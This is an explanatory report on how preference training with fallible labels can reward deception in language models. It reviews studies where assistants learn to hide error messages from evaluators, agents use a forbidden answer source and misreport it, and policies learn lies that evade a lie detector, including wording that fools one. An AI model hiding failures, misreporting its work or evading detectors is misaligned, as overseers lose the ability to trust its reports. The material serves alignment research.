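# How post-training on cheap, fallible labels can teach a language model to deceive

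## Training a language model on judgements of its answers

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which teaches it to continue documents. A later phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In much of post-training, a person or a program marks some of the model's answers as better than others, and training then makes answers like the better ones more frequent. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT.

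Many of the judgements are cheap to collect, and some of them are wrong. An annotator with only three minutes, a user who doesn't know the subject, or a small model used in place of either may approve a false answer because it looks right. Training on such approvals can reward answers that only seem honest over honest ones, even if no developer wants this. Whether it does depends on how the training works.

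### From a pair of answers to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic recipe into three steps. Developers teach the model to follow instructions, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

The instruction step is the simplest. After its first training, a model may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. The instruction step trains it on example questions with good answers, and it then replies that the capital is Paris. Developers keep a copy of the model at this stage, called the reference model, and use it to limit how far later training can change the model.

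Next the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a labeller picks one. The labeller can be a paid annotator, a user, or another model. Some interfaces allow degrees of preference. Anthropic's early one had an eight-point scale, but its developers reduced each judgement to a binary choice before training. The resulting preference label records which answer was chosen and which was rejected, but not why. Both answers may be false, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only the better of the two.

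Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people can read, so developers fit a reward model to the preference labels. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for any answer. The standard way to connect such numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{\exp(r_a)}{\exp(r_a) + \exp(r_b)}$$

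Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of the two answers, and only the difference between them affects the probability. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to simulate labellers. With scores from that paper of 2 for answer a and 1 for answer b, the chance that the labeller picks a is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If a's score drops to −1, the chance falls to about 12%.

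Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. If labellers prefer one kind of answer to another 73% of the time, the reward model should end up with a gap of about one point between the two kinds. The formula has no term for truth, so a consistent preference for confident falsehoods produces a gap in the same way as a consistent preference for accuracy.

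### Training the policy

In the last step the language model, which now goes by the name of policy, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without a brake, the policy could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from the reference model's. The policy $\pi$ should maximise

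$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and the coefficient beta sets the price of moving. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is an average over the policy's own answers: for each one, take the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

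$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by one point. With beta at 1, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With beta at 0.1, it gives that answer about 22,000 times as often as the other. So if the penalty is weak, a modest preference among labellers can lead the policy to give the preferred answer almost every time. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, because it has to find the high-scoring answers first.

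Four algorithms come up repeatedly in the experiments on deception:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns on-policy, from answers that the policy has just produced. It clips its updates so that one batch of answers cannot move the policy far.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is also on-policy. It samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average, which spares it the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward.
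- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In its standard form it is off-policy, since the pairs come from a fixed set.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) works from single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it suits feedback from users. It too normally learns off-policy.

Some tasks need no labeller. A program can compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the known result, or run tests on a piece of code, and return a reward of 1 or 0. These automatically checked rewards now make up a larger share of post-training than they did when ChatGPT appeared. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained with them on roughly 10,000 prompts after a stage with about a million preference pairs. Reasoning models since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 have relied on them far more heavily,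 and several developers have dropped the KL penalty in those runs, partly because a checked reward is harder to exploit. Preference labels are still used because some answers, such as a medical explanation or a summary of a contract, have no simple test. DeepSeek R1's final stage mixed checked problems with general requests scored by reward models.

### Three rewards for the same answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward is how good an answer is. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. The judged reward is how good the labeller thinks the answer is. The training reward, which this report has so far called "reward", is the score that the policy learns from, usually given by a reward model trained to imitate labellers.

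A labeller might have three minutes to choose between two answers about why the captain in a long story turned the ship around. Answer A correctly says that a fuel line had cracked, which one sentence in the middle of the story mentions. Answer B wrongly blames a mutiny and gives two quotations as evidence, one of them invented. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The labeller finds the genuine quotation, runs out of time and picks B, so the judged reward favours B. A reward model fitted to many such picks might give B a score of 2 and A a score of 1, and training on these scores would then push the policy towards answers like B.

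If the labeller has an hour to judge the answers, she discovers the invented quotation and picks A, so judged and true reward agree again. The reward model's scores don't change until someone retrains it, so the training reward is still higher for B.

In both versions the policy can raise the training reward without raising the true reward, which is called reward hacking. Wen and colleagues argue that people can recognise and reject a bad answer that fools only the reward model. A bad answer that also fools the labeller is not caught this way. It should also be harder for training to find, because the policy never observes the judged reward directly and has to exploit a weakness that people and the reward model share.

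### Who labels, and how often they agree with experts

Cheap labels come from contract annotators, users, and increasingly other models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. He describes collecting human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the training process, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the leading models is unknown. The public evidence on labellers' accuracy comes from related tasks, and little of it measures how often they catch a deceptive answer.

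Crowd workers, who take small paid jobs through platforms such as Prolific, are the nearest public stand-in for contract annotators. They can do well. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of 120 German TikTok comments that might contain hate speech. But a comment is short enough to read in full, and a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which used the subtler task of deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers were right about 69% of the time and locally recruited students 80.8%. Workers who declared expertise in English did no better than the others, so selecting recruits by self-declared expertise may not produce better labels.

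Crowd workers did much worse when they rated summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared their ratings with experts' on consistency, meaning whether a summary stays true to its source. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is chance, the crowd scored −0.35, while Gemma 3, an open model from Google, scored 0.65. The experts gave mostly high marks for consistency, so part of the crowd's result may come from using the rating scale differently. Even so, the crowd's ratings are poor labels for teaching a model to summarise faithfully.

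Users are not asked to check facts before they vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used an AI judge to sort answers into three bins of factual accuracy. In the 34,603 comparisons where the two answers fell into different bins, users preferred the answer it rated more accurate 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The judge is also fallible. When a second AI judge also scored the two answers differently, the judges agreed on which was more accurate in 84% of cases. Users may also reasonably prefer a clear answer with a small error to an accurate but confusing one.

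Individual cases show how much a user's own knowledge matters. A fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found 12 answers with factual claims in a sample of 50, and nine of them contained an error. Two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. An expert on Italian comics kept pressing the model and caught it inventing things. Another user, who asked about COVID vaccines, dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

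An older, much-cited figure is that AI judges agree with human preferences on general chat over 80% of the time, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) credits to Zheng. A judge that shares people's blind spots does well on this measure. Agreement with experts is lower. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements about AI-written research reports, while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%, but the test covered just ten pairs of reports.

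*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a less favourable result from law, where GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored the answers higher than the examining committee did and largely missed the legal and logical flaws that the committee listed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges are probably better. But it is also the model that Lambert uses to illustrate the price of under a cent, and price is the reason for using an AI labeller.

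For training, the direction of labelling errors matters at least as much as their number. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, shrinking the gap between two scores but leaving the better answer ahead. Errors that lean one way can put the worse answer ahead, and more labels of the same kind won't help. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. This seems to understate human bias. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers rated replies higher than experts did on 18 of 21 components of empathy, a bias that a reward model could learn.

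### What counts as a deceptive answer

Under the broader of two working definitions, an answer is deceptive if it leads its judge to a false belief. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a related mathematical criterion, which is whether a policy increases the amount by which its judge overestimates it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use the narrow definition of deception in their experiments with DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each example has a prompt containing facts, a user's question, and a pair of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. An answer is deceptive if it contradicts information in the prompt. For example, if the prompt includes the fact that a used car has been in an accident, an answer that denies the accident is deceptive whether or not the buyer believes it.

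Neither definition requires intent, although some researchers include it in theirs. The broad definition therefore counts honest mistakes as deception, such as when a model is wrong about the captain's motive and persuades the labeller. The narrow one at least requires that the correct information was in the model's input, but it excludes answers that mislead by omission or by a false claim about something the prompt never mentions.

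The classic example of deception without intent predates chat assistants. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, June 2017) described work with DeepMind in which people compared pairs of short video clips and a program learned a reward from their choices. About 900 choices, less than an hour of one person's time, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The evaluators had only partial information, which can be enough to make them reward deception. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate depth.

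## How judging from partial information rewards deception

A short calculation shows why random labelling errors leave the better answer ahead. Imagine a labeller who would choose the better answer a over answer b with probability P, except that a fraction e of her labels flip at random, perhaps because she clicks the wrong button. The probability that the recorded choice is a becomes

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

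Subtracting one half from both sides gives $P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)(P - \tfrac{1}{2})$. So if e is below one half, P' stays on the same side of one half as P, and the better answer still wins more often. With P at 73% and a fifth of the labels flipped, the better answer wins about 64% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such labels would score the two answers about 0.57 points apart instead of one point apart.

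Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer do more damage than random errors, even at a lower rate. Suppose 10% of comparisons are between a true answer and a false one with an invented quotation, and labellers pick the false one 60% of the time. In all other comparisons, they are wrong 5% of the time. Their overall error rate is only 10.5%, but a reward model fitted to these labels will score false answers with invented quotations above true ones.

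Missing information tends to cause mistakes of this harmful sort, because a policy's own actions can affect what the labeller gets to see.

### An assistant that can hide its errors

In Lang and colleagues' mathematical model, an assistant carries out a task and an evaluator sees only part of what happens. She forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced what she saw. She can't observe the true return, which is the total reward for what actually happened, so she averages the return over her belief to get the apparent return. She then chooses between two attempts by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their apparent returns as scores.

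The learning system is built on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats her approval of what she thought the assistant did as approval of what it actually did. Her choices depend only on differences in apparent return, so a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons recovers the apparent return exactly, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average apparent return. Because the reward model matches her judgments, the problems in this model all come from the difference between apparent and true return.

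In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a short instruction that discards error messages, so the log still shows a success but not a failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further r points.

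A log that mentions only the driver is therefore ambiguous. The assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the failure, for a return of −4 − r. If s is the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability she gives to a hidden failure, the apparent return of this log is

$$(1-s)\cdot 1 + s\,(-4-r) = 1 - s(5+r)$$

A failure that shows up in the log has an apparent return of −4. Hiding errors therefore has a higher apparent return whenever 1 − s(5 + r) is above −4, or equivalently when s is below 5/(5 + r). When r is 1, this threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who dislikes cover-ups and thinks the assistant is probably hiding something will still train it to hide errors unless her suspicion is above 83%. A stronger dislike lowers the threshold, to 50% when r is 5.

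The returns below are for an installation that works half the time, with r at 1.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training favours hiding errors at 50% suspicion, but at 90% it favours logging them, which is the best policy. The situation is similar for a booking assistant whose users cannot see a failed tool call.

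More suspicion is not always better. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver, since trying CUDA and logging errors has a true return of −2.5. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion thinks the short log is probably a cover-up and rates stopping at −4.4. It rates trying CUDA at about −2.9 if the assistant hides errors and at −2.5 if it logs them. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that fails 90% of the time, because logging the errors shows that it hid nothing. With suspicion below 83%, it learns to hide errors instead. It doesn't learn to stop at any level of suspicion, because an attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping if the installation fails, and a much better log if it succeeds.

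### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give names to these two failures. They start from the evaluator's mistakes. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaged over everything a policy $\pi$ does, the quantities satisfy

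$$A(\pi) = T(\pi) + O(\pi) - U(\pi)$$

where A is the apparent return, T the true return, O the overestimation and U the underestimation.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has both a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return than another policy. For example, hiding errors at 50% suspicion has an apparent return of 4.5, made up of a true return of 3 and an overestimation of 1.5. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than another policy but also a lower true return. The doomed CUDA installation removes 5.4 points of underestimation but lowers the true return by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, so that the supervisor is well informed but there is no time to plan the next steps.

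Their central theorem makes four assumptions:

- The same course of events always produces the same observations.
- The evaluator chooses between attempts in the way described above.
- The learning system has unlimited comparisons and takes them at face value.
- Training finds a policy h that is the best possible by apparent return.

If a policy b is best by true return but not apparently best, and h is not truly best, then h must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with b.

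The proof takes a few lines. By assumption A(h) is greater than A(b), and T(b) is greater than T(h). Writing out the identity for each policy and subtracting gives

$$[O(h)-O(b)] + [U(b)-U(h)] = [A(h)-A(b)] + [T(b)-T(h)] > 0$$

At least one bracket on the left must be positive. If O(h) exceeds O(b), then h has more overestimation than b and a higher apparent return. This is called deceptive inflation. If U(b) exceeds U(h), then h has less underestimation than b and a lower true return. This is called overjustification.

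The same equation shows that the evaluator's errors must shift in the policy's favour by at least the amount of true return lost. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem in this form. The theorem doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also the best, as with 90% suspicion in the table, so it doesn't show that partial information always does damage.

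The same problem arises without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to DPO, which fits an implicit reward to the same preference labels and so optimises the same apparent return.

The evaluator cannot always avoid this problem by choosing more cleverly. The paper gives an abstract example with three actions, which one can picture as a real repair, a fake repair and no repair. No pattern of choices trains the policy to prefer the real repair. The real and fake repairs look identical when they go as planned, but the real one occasionally fails in plain view. If the evaluator favours machines that look repaired, the policy learns to fake repairs, which never visibly fail. If she favours machines that look broken, the policy learns to leave them broken.

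### How far the theory reaches

Lang and colleagues checked their predictions in simulation. They fitted a reward model to the choices of a simulated evaluator, computed the best policy for it, and repeated this for many values of the penalty and the suspicion. In the CUDA example, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values the formula predicts.

A companion example involves NumPy, a library for the programming language Python. A successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant turns on a long, detailed output, which the evaluator prefers not to read. If she tends to assume that an empty log means success, the assistant learns to skip the installation and get credit for it anyway. If she doesn't, it learns to produce the long output. With even odds of success and a penalty of 1 point for the long output, the theory predicts the switch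 when she gives silent success a probability of 30%. The assistant doesn't learn the quiet installation she wants on either side of that threshold. The simulations matched the theory except in four settings, where the assistant used the long output although the formula predicted that it would skip the installation.

These simulations are a good check on the algebra but weak evidence about people, because the simulated evaluator chooses by the formula that the theory assumes. Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every course of events or compute averages over them. Lang and colleagues admit this and argue that their assumptions are generous, so results in practice should be at least as bad.

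That seems right for most human failings, but the theory may be too pessimistic because it assumes the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. A real evaluator might notice that short logs usually turn out to omit failures, and grow more suspicious. Lang and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where she knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, average apparent return equals average true return. She could then score the policy correctly without watching it. Real labellers are far from this extreme, and a reward model fitted to their earlier labels doesn't change until someone retrains it.

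*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides some direct evidence that beliefs about an AI system affect labels. In its human study, priming participants with different ideas of what an agent could do had a statistically significant effect on which behaviour they preferred. This supports the premise that labels reflect what people believe is going on. It also suggests that a labeller's beliefs are easy to shift, which makes them harder to represent as a fixed set of probabilities.

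The theorem also describes only the end point of perfect training. A policy that never tries discarding its error messages is never rewarded for it, and the KL penalty may keep the policy close to a reference model that rarely discards them. The installation examples are tiny, too. The CUDA one has seven states and only six policies worth comparing.

Li and colleagues tested larger language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, working as agents. In one task the models answered questions by searching, but could also use a forbidden source of correct answers. They used this source less than 1% of the time before reinforcement learning on task success, and more than 99% of the time afterwards. This is strong evidence that agents learn to break rules when the reward doesn't depend on how they got their results. The evidence for lying is weaker. The trained agents passed off the forbidden answers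 as ordinary search results in only about 5% to 15% of cases. In a role-playing task where the agent could admit or conceal a mistake, deception rose slightly after training in one model, fell slightly in another and fell from 69% to 31% in the largest.

### Asking the assistant what happened

An evaluator who suspects a hidden error can learn about it by asking the assistant only if the assistant answers honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that training on human labels may not produce honest answers.

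"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents a thought experiment in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each of many possible action sequences, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they keep the diamond safe, and others because they swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict footage from a camera it is about to tamper with, the system must represent the tampering in some form. So its developers add a reporter, a component that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases in which people are confident of the right answer.

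Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and fit the labels equally well. But if the footage fools a person into mislabeling a case, the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't, so the simulator fits the labels better. Random labeling errors give it no such advantage, because it can't predict them. The difference between the reporters matters in cases that people can't judge. When the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the translator answers that it is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

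This argument concerns how well each reporter fits the labels, and two reporters that fit equally well need not be equally likely to emerge from training. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the translator is the more natural outcome, because the system already understands the situation and only needs to express it. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that could fail. They do establish that developers cannot tell from high accuracy on human labels which reporter they have.

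Developers would need something other than accuracy to tell the two apart. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original argument, discusses one possible test in *ELK prize results*, its review of outside proposals. A human simulator has to contain some model of human reasoning, so developers could try to recognise it by testing whether its internal activations help another model predict human behaviour. In 2024 Lang and colleagues still described finding out what a model knows in this way as an unsolved problem.

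### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Developers could also accept that evaluators have limited information and change how the learning system interprets their labels. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the learning system takes into account that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the object, it can treat their approval as a reward for grasping and stop rewarding the hand for only appearing to grasp from the camera's angle.

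Lang and colleagues tried this fix on four versions of the installation examples, all of which standard training had got wrong. They gave the learning system the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. The resulting policy was truly optimal in three of the four.

The repair did not stop the policy from hiding errors in the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices depend only on the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she considers them equally likely and values each at 10 points. She would make the same choices if she valued success with error messages off at 30 and success with error messages on at −10, because the average would still be 10. No number of further comparisons could rule out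 this second set of values, and a policy trained on it would hide errors.

The general result is that the evaluator's choices determine the return only up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. In linear algebra, this is the set

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ turns returns into apparent returns by averaging over the evaluator's belief. Its kernel contains every change to the returns that leaves all apparent returns unchanged. The image of $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the returns that some reward function could generate. If the two sets share only zero, enough comparisons identify the right return.

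That condition holds in the NumPy example, and the repair worked in both versions. The condition doesn't hold in the CUDA example, but the repair still worked in the version with a 10% chance of success. Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck, so their theory explains only two of the three successes.

The repair also requires someone to know what the evaluator believes. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. But nobody could write down a real labeller's probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré call such beliefs unrealistic, and instead describe a belief by how strongly the evaluator thinks each of a set of features is present, such as whether a proof is correct. The evaluator can then be wrong about many individual cases, but she must recognise each kind of flaw some of the time, because otherwise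 her labels contain no information about how much she minds it.

To estimate these beliefs, Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations. Developers could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might share the evaluator's blind spots. If the evaluator lacks information but not skill, they suggest a simpler method of fitting the reward model only to the part of the record she saw, then using it to score the complete record. They tested none of these proposals. They point out that a model prompted to imitate a person may change only what it writes, while its internal representations still reflect things the person would have missed.

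## From mistaken judgements to a reward for undetected lies

Lang and Forré's proposals leave the labeller as poorly informed as before and correct for her lack of information afterwards. Developers could also warn her when an answer looks deceptive. A detector that caught most deceptive answers would turn most mistaken approvals into rejections, but the labels would still reward any deceptive answer it missed.

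Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built an experiment around this problem, in which a developer has two sources of labels. A cheap labeller misses deception and prefers deceptive answers to truthful ones. An expert labeller recognises and rejects deception, but is too expensive to use on every answer. The developer pays experts to label a small sample, trains a lie detector on those labels, and runs it on all the other answers. Experts then label the answers it flags, and the cheap labeller labels the rest.

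Cundy and Gleave call this arrangement SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, and they expect developers to adopt something like it to save money. Giving ordinary annotators an alarm that flags deception would be equivalent, with one person doing both labellers' jobs. In the experiment, a formula replaces both labellers, so the researchers had to know in advance which answers were deceptive.

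### A dataset of truths and lies

DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of answers, supplies that knowledge. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) wrote both the prompts and the answers. Each prompt gives an AI assistant a role and several pieces of information, at least one of them sensitive, and the user's question touches on the sensitive information.

In one example the assistant is an entertainment app that recommends content to users and reports to the company's executives. Its prompt mentions a 12% rise in usage, good reviews for a new interface, a forthcoming playlist feature and a marketing campaign. It also includes a log entry recording that on 1 September a faulty filter recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users. The chief financial officer has heard rumours and asks whether anything unusual happened. The truthful answer describes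 the incident. The deceptive answer denies any incident and mentions the rise in usage, which is true and makes the denial more reassuring.

The instructions for writing the examples specified four types of lie: omission, fabrication, exaggeration and minimisation. A careful reader with unlimited time should be able to spot any of these lies, but a hurried reader might miss the harder ones. Every example has a difficulty rating, based partly on the user's seniority and the amount of irrelevant information in the prompt. The experiments don't use this rating, so the simulated cheap labeller is as likely to miss a crude lie as a subtle one.

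Under the narrow definition of deception, a deceptive answer contradicts the prompt, but some of DolusChat's "deceptive" answers mislead only by leaving something out. In an example that Hollinsworth and colleagues reproduce, someone at a media company has mistakenly sent a sensitive diplomatic email to an outside journalist, and the head of information security asks which threats to prioritise. The deceptive answer recommends system updates and staff training and doesn't mention the email. This is misleading, but it contradicts nothing in the prompt.

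Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the examples for the detector and 5% for the final evaluation. The remaining 58,500 pairs go to the simulated labellers.

### How the detector works

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Cundy and Gleave feed a prompt and an answer to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and take the activations from its middle layer at the end of the answer. The detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

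$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot a + b))}$$

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights are fitted on 2,925 pairs in which the truthful answer is known, as if experts had labelled them. Another 325 pairs are used to choose the threshold, the probability above which the detector flags an answer.

Other models wrote the answers in DolusChat, so Llama is reading these lies, not telling them. The detector picks up how Llama represents an answer that conflicts with its prompt, which may have nothing to do with an intention to deceive. Cundy and Gleave also apply the detector only to the original Llama, never to the policy in training, so the policy can't escape detection by changing its own activations, only by changing its words.

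The detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer 99.3% of the time. This probability is called the AUC, and random guessing would give 50%. In practice the threshold matters more, because lowering it catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, the detector caught about 68% of lies. With it set to flag 1%, the detector caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

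Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector that should have been easier to interpret. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features with short descriptions. They kept 1,598 features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". The detector's AUC was only 90.3%, so the raw activations evidently contain information about deception that these features lack.

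To see what the detector responds to, Cundy and Gleave rewrote the answers to one question by hand. A visitor to a virtual museum asks whether anyone has independently verified a company's environmental achievement, which the AI running the museum has made up. The detector gave the dataset's false "yes" a probability of lying above 0.9999. When they changed a few words so that the answer denied any verification, the probability fell almost to zero. Versions of the lie in Russian, in casual speech and in verse all scored above 0.999. But a lie padded with phrases that are common in DolusChat's truthful answers, such as "unfortunately" and "I need to inform you", scored 0.07. This is one example, chosen and edited by the researchers, but it shows that the detector relies partly on wording, so some lies can pass because of how they are phrased.

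### The labelling rule

The simulated labellers give a truthful answer 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a caught lie −1. A program then draws each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability. As in the earlier example, an undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of pairs, and a caught lie does so in about 12%.

Cundy and Gleave print 5% as the chance that a caught lie wins its pair, but their own formula gives 12%, as do Hollinsworth and colleagues. The formula gives 5% for a gap of three points, so the mistake may have come from comparing a caught lie with an undetected one. It shouldn't have affected the experiment if the program drew its labels from the formula. But even with a perfect detector, one should expect lies to win 12% of the pairs, not 5%.

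A truthful answer scores 1 even if the detector flags it, because the expert recognises that it is true. So false alarms waste the expert's time but don't change the labels.

These scores are the judged reward. The true reward is higher for the truthful answer in every pair. The training reward comes from a reward model trained on the text of both answers and the label marking the winner, but not on the scores or the detector's flags.

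### When lying pays

Suppose a policy lies in answer to every question, and its lies are as easy to catch as those in the dataset. If the detector's catch rate is q, the average score of these lies is

$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$$

Truth always scores 1, so indiscriminate lying has a higher average score only if q is below one third. The labels give a similar threshold, since a lie wins its pair with probability 0.73(1 − q) + 0.12q, which is above one half only if q is below about 0.38. The two thresholds differ slightly because the Bradley-Terry probability isn't linear in the score.

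Cundy and Gleave work out the average score for a catch rate of 80%. The other figures below follow from the same rule.

| Catch rate | Average score of indiscriminate lies | Pairs won by the lie | Undetected lies in 58,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 73% | 58,500 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 55% | 40,950 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 36% | 23,400 |
| 80% | −0.4 | 24% | 11,700 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18% | 5,850 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 13% | 585 |

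The experiments used catch rates in the lower part of this table. Cundy and Gleave found that they could not set a catch rate below about 50 to 60%, because even a threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm on their small validation set caught that share of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues used catch rates from 60% to 99%. At all these rates, the labels favour the truthful response in most pairs, so a developer who inspected them might well expect training to favour honesty.

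But a policy that tells only lies the detector misses scores 2 at any catch rate below 100%. A better detector makes such lies rarer but doesn't reduce the reward for them. In the CUDA example, by contrast, a more suspicious evaluator gave a lower rating to every log that might conceal a failure.

The policy doesn't have to evade the detector every time. If a share s of its lies pass, they score 3s − 1 on average, which is more than truth scores when s exceeds two thirds. If the detector catches 90% of the lies in the dataset, only a tenth pass, so the policy would have to find a way of lying that passes nearly seven times as often. This sometimes happens in training, and depending on the settings, Cundy and Gleave's policies ranged from mostly honest to deceptive in over 85% of their answers.

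### What the reward model has to recognise

The policy can learn to tell lies that go undetected only if the reward model scores them highly, and to do that the reward model has to identify them from their text. If it can't, and gives every lie the same score, then at a catch rate of 80% lies win 24% of pairs. The score that best fits the labels is then about 1.1 points below truth, and a policy trained on it would learn to be honest. A reward model that could identify every undetected lie would score those lies one point above truth. A reward model therefore rewards deception more as it reproduces this labeller's preferences more accurately.

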